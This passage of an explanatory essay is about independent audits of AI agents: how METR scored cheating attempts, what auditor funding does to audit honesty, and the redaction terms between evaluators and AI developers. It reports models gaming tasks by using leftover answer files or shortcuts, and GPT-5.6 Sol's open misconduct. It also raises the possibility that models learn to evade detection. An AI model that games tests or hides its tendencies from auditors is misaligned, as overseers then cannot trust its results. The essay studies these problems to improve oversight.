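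| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR published all three and considered none of them a robust measurement. It also warned that the wording of a task, or of the general instructions to the model, can affect how often a model cheats, so a report should include that wording.

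A director could face the same problem with a much simpler test. Suppose an agent makes 68 of 80 trial payments correctly, gets two wrong, and in the other ten finds the answers in a file that the tester forgot to remove. With a uniform prior, the agent's expected failure rate is 3.7% if the tester counts those ten as successes, 4.2% if he leaves them out, and 15.9% if he counts them as failures. If the director's limit is 10%, she would delegate in the first two cases but not the third.

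None of these rules is right for every purpose. The answer file won't exist in real work, so counting the ten as successes overstates the agent's competence. Leaving them out is fair only if they were as easy as the rest, and an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. When METR left out cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. Counting the ten as failures makes sense if the director mainly wants to know whether the agent stays within its authority, though it may understate how many bills the agent could have paid correctly. The tester should therefore publish all three counts, 68, two and ten, so that the director can apply the rule that suits her purpose.

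Testers can do this only if they know how the agent reached each answer. Chen and colleagues, introducing *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, argue that evaluators must examine everything an agent did, because it may have taken a shortcut. They add that leading developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. A report should record whether the auditor saw the full reasoning or only a summary. METR stated that it had the full reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol.

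### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason not to fail the vendor's agent. Suppose the director's auditor changes a share x of fails to passes. The value of delegating after a pass then falls from 4 to 4 − 14x, so the audit becomes worthless once the auditor passes 29% of the agents that should have failed. The published test results may show no sign of this.

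Pollution audits show how much incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, when about 59% did, so they can't have caught much more than 12% of these violations.

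For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams also repeated, or "back-checked", some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

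An improvement of that size would make a large difference to the director. An audit that passes 60% of untrustworthy agents and has a 5% false-alarm rate is worthless to her. Cutting those false passes by 80% would lower the 60% to 12% and make the audit worth 5.4.

The Gujarat researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than finding out what an AI agent would do with more power. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent auditors may disagree about what a model's behaviour means. Back-checks would work better for an agent's routine tasks. For example, a second auditor could rerun a random tenth of the trial payments on the same version of the agent and compare the results.

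Developers of the most advanced models still choose their own auditors, and some pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly funds its own evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could order back-checks, but developers would still choose their auditors unless the body made that choice instead.

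An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still have reasons to be gentle with it. METR acknowledged in May that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. It contested relatively few redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but an auditor that holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones will give too favourable a picture.

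### Who decides what the public sees

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said the review was informally meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

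Such terms became a public dispute in the autumn, after several developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, access like that of senior staff, and protection from retaliation over unflattering findings. Under its terms, a company could redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. It also opposes any payment that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between evaluator and company, a condition that Accenture would not meet.

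Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received access broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture. But evaluators at the lowest level of Anthropic's three-level system need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

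Apollo Research, one of four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. thezvi quotes the agreement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. If Apollo can't independently establish something it learned from an employee, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

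thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the access of an employee. The rule about employees also matters more if staff are afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them blamed the way they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

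METR's terms with Anthropic changed within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. They reported that Anthropic did neither and that their conclusions stayed the same. On 14 October, METR published an approach to risk assessment with new transparency rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, explains that under this approach METR may disclose whether a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the May pilot, METR had mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

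### What a redaction can hide

The November review shows what readers gain from this rule and what they still lack. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

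Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. The director would have the same complaint if a vendor reported a failure rate "below 10%" when its private estimate was 9.8%, with an interval from 5% to 16%. A reader whose decision depends on a threshold needs both the estimate and its interval.

METR could correct this impression because it had seen the private report and was free to discuss the difference. But it could not show readers all the evidence for its own conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk were redacted. Readers have to trust METR about what those findings show.

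### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some details of an audit would do harm. Instructions that got a model to help with a weapon could work for someone else. Even a table of catch rates can help an attacker. A dishonest supplier who reads that an audit catches replayed payments but rarely catches overcharging will overcharge. The director needs the same table, but the auditor can give it to her in confidence.

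Publishing the test tasks also lets developers train their models to pass them, and the audit may then catch fewer untrustworthy agents. A developer might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, by training the model until it stops failing. METR regarded GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

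The strongest reason to publish more comes from Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Even when a developer reports good test results, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on the tests. An auditor can certify a bridge because engineers agree on what a sound bridge is. Without such agreement, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can find mistakes in the auditor's reasoning and develop better methods. This argument applies most strongly to audits of a model's aims, and less to a test of invoice payments, where people can usually agree on whether the agent paid the right sum.

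Auditors can meet much of this demand without releasing the live test. They could publish tasks after replacing them, and let a second group of researchers inspect the current ones in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public receive a summary or redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators see the full one. The public version should still include the number of tasks, the scoring rule, and the error rates with their intervals. An overall catch rate, such as 40 out of 50, doesn't give an attacker a method or a developer anything to train on. If a vendor withholds even that figure, the director should treat the catch rate as unmeasured.
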